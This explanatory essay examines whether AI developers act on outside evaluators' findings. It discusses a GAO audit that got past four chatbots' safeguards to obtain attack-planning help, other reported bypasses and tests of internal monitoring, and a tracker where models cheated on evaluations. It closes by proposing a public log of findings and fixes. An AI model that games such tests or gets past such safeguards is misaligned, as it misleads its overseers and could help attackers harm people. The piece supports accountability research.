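Some findings may never have reached anyone who could act on them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluators contracted by a company from independent ones. A contracted evaluator normally knows whom to tell, but an independent one may not. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out that professional software testers have rules on whom to tell about a weakness and when, while he simply publishes a paper when he finds one in an AI model. According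 to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, people who find flaws in AI tend to keep quiet, email one company or post on social media.

This could explain some of the silence about academic findings. It is a poor explanation for silence about findings by UK AISI or METR, which are in regular contact with the largest developers.

Other findings may not have needed a repair. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A company might examine an alarming result and correctly conclude that it came from a faulty test.

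The company could publish that conclusion, but by the study's definition this would not count as a response, because the company had taken no measure to reduce the risk. A well-argued public rejection is much better than silence, so counting the two separately would be useful. Timing may also matter, because the study came out less than three months after the period it covers, which gave companies little time to respond to the latest findings.

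But the study may also understate the problem, because it can include only published findings. Charnock and colleagues warn that some agreements could include an exit clause that lets a developer withhold adverse findings and disclose only that a review took place. They add that METR removed some supporting context from its *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission, although the companies had no right to approve the report.

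Because the study focuses on empirical findings, it probably also leaves out some serious criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This is an important objection to the company's safety case, but the study would probably exclude it because it isn't a test result.

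In an earlier study, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. The study had a similar limitation because its scores depend on what companies disclose. A careful company that publishes little could score lower than a less careful one that publishes a lot.

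### Changes that developers credit to outside testers

Companies sometimes say publicly that an outsider's work led to a change. The table lists four examples, along with any checks by someone outside the company.

| Outside work | Change the developer reported | Outside check of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, 2025 | A revised experiment, with reasons for rejecting other advice | None reported |
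| UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, 2026 | The problem addressed in the launch version | UK AISI could not verify it |
| METR and Redwood's tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026 | Repairs to production safeguards | Not verified when the evaluators published |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, 2026 | A new filter against the method | US government testers, according to Anthropic |

These examples show that outside tests can lead to useful repairs. But the only repair outsiders are reported to have checked is Fable 5's filter, and the US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend that model. Without that pressure, companies seemed willing to make repairs but did not wait for outsiders to confirm them.

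OpenAI has also described outside work that informed a release without saying what the work changed. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company asked experts to test their own biological scenarios on a version that did not refuse harmful requests, and to rate how much the model would help someone with less experience. OpenAI says this work was part of its overall assessment for deployment, but not whether the ratings led it to add a safeguard or reconsider a release date. A high rating may have confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made, which would still have been useful.

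### Whether commercial pressure explains the silence

The study does not show that commercial pressure caused the missing responses. A company could also fail to respond because it has too few safety staff, disagrees with the finding or has no procedure for handling reports. The overall figures combine different companies and kinds of evaluator, so readers cannot use them to separate these explanations.

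A better test would compare cheap repairs with expensive ones. If companies often added filters but rarely delayed a launch or restricted access, even when evaluators recommended it, cost would be a likely reason, whereas a staff shortage should slow every kind of response. Researchers could also compare how companies responded to findings that arrived in the two weeks before a launch and to similar findings at quieter times.

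There may be too little data for such comparisons. If the 25 documented responses came from five companies, each company would have only five on average. A difference between two companies could then easily be due to chance, or to one of them writing longer system cards.

None of the developers appears to have replied publicly to the study. A company that thinks the study treats it unfairly could publish a dated list of the findings it has acted on, without details that would help an attacker.

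### An audit that includes the companies' replies

On the day the Belfer Center published the study, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released a report that included replies from the companies it had tested. Its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that, in less than 12 hours of testing on each, the investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information useful for planning an attack.

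Google and SpaceXAI told GAO that they were improving or had strengthened their safeguards. As reported, these statements are too general to meet Casper and his co-authors' definition of a response. Google added, fairly, that GAO had tested earlier models, but this doesn't show whether the newer ones have the same weakness.

Anthropic questioned how much the tests proved. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between the platforms. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. A count of repairs would not show which parts of Anthropic's objection GAO accepted.

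OpenAI came closest to reporting a retest. It sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). As of GAO's report, nobody outside OpenAI had verified this result. Replaying old requests also shows only that the old attack works less well, and an attacker would adapt the requests to the new model.

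GAO's report is difficult to use as a record of how companies responded. GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which results, so readers cannot match a company's reply to the specific fault in its product. Two companies also removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, but GAO itself could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### A public log of findings and responses

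A public log could answer most of the questions that the Belfer study leaves open. It would list each significant finding with the date the company received it, what the company did, why, and the result of a retest. If the log also gave the planned launch date, readers could see whether companies responded differently when a finding arrived close to a launch. An invented entry might look like this:

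| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Received | 3 March |
| Finding | An attack got past the hacking filter in 40 of 50 attempts |
| Version tested | Release candidate with standard safeguards |
| Planned launch on 3 March | 12 March |
| Response | New filter added on 8 March; launch date kept |
| Reason | The company expected the filter to stop most attackers |
| Retest | The same evaluator succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts on 10 March |
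| Next step | Closer monitoring and another retest by 1 April |

Readers might still disagree about whether the company should have launched the model, but they would know that it had acted on the finding and how much risk remained. If the company had done nothing, readers could tell from its reason whether it thought the test was faulty or accepted the risk.

Kalkar and colleagues propose part of this system. Under their plan, a company would document what it did and why, and send that record to the evaluator and an oversight body. The evaluator would then retest the model and check that the fix had not caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while lessons from many evaluations would circulate anonymously. Those lessons would help other developers, but the public can't tell whether a company fixed its model unless the company is named.

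The main objection is that a log could help attackers. Entries would have to leave out working attack methods, and some could appear only after the company had fixed the problem. An oversight body could keep the full version and confirm that the public one was accurate. Delayed entries should also have a publication deadline, or a company could keep one secret by never finishing the fix.

Companies might also leave out embarrassing findings or dispute how serious they are. The evaluator should therefore be able to open an entry, and the company should be able to add its own view. For independent researchers to open entries, they would need a known address where they could send findings and get a dated receipt.

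The workload should be manageable, since the study's 179 significant findings came from 42 months of reports, or about four a month across all the developers. A log would probably attract more reports, including poor ones, so someone would have to screen them. Retesting would take more effort than keeping the log, and evaluators already have little time before launches. They could save time by rerunning only the tests for the part of the system the repair affected, plus a small sample of the others.

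Retests can reveal a change even when a company says nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Raji and Buolamwini retested commercial face-classification software a year after an audit called Gender Shades. The companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company the audit hadn't named showed no such improvement. This suggests that public criticism helped, although with so few companies the difference could have other causes.

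Some retesting of frontier models may already have begun. Gray Swan now publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 indicators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In 25 scenarios where models could score well without doing the assigned task, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies it ranks, since it has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and developed some other tests with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. If Google's next Flash model does much better on the same scenarios, the tracker will show it, but Google would have to say whether an outside finding led to the improvement.
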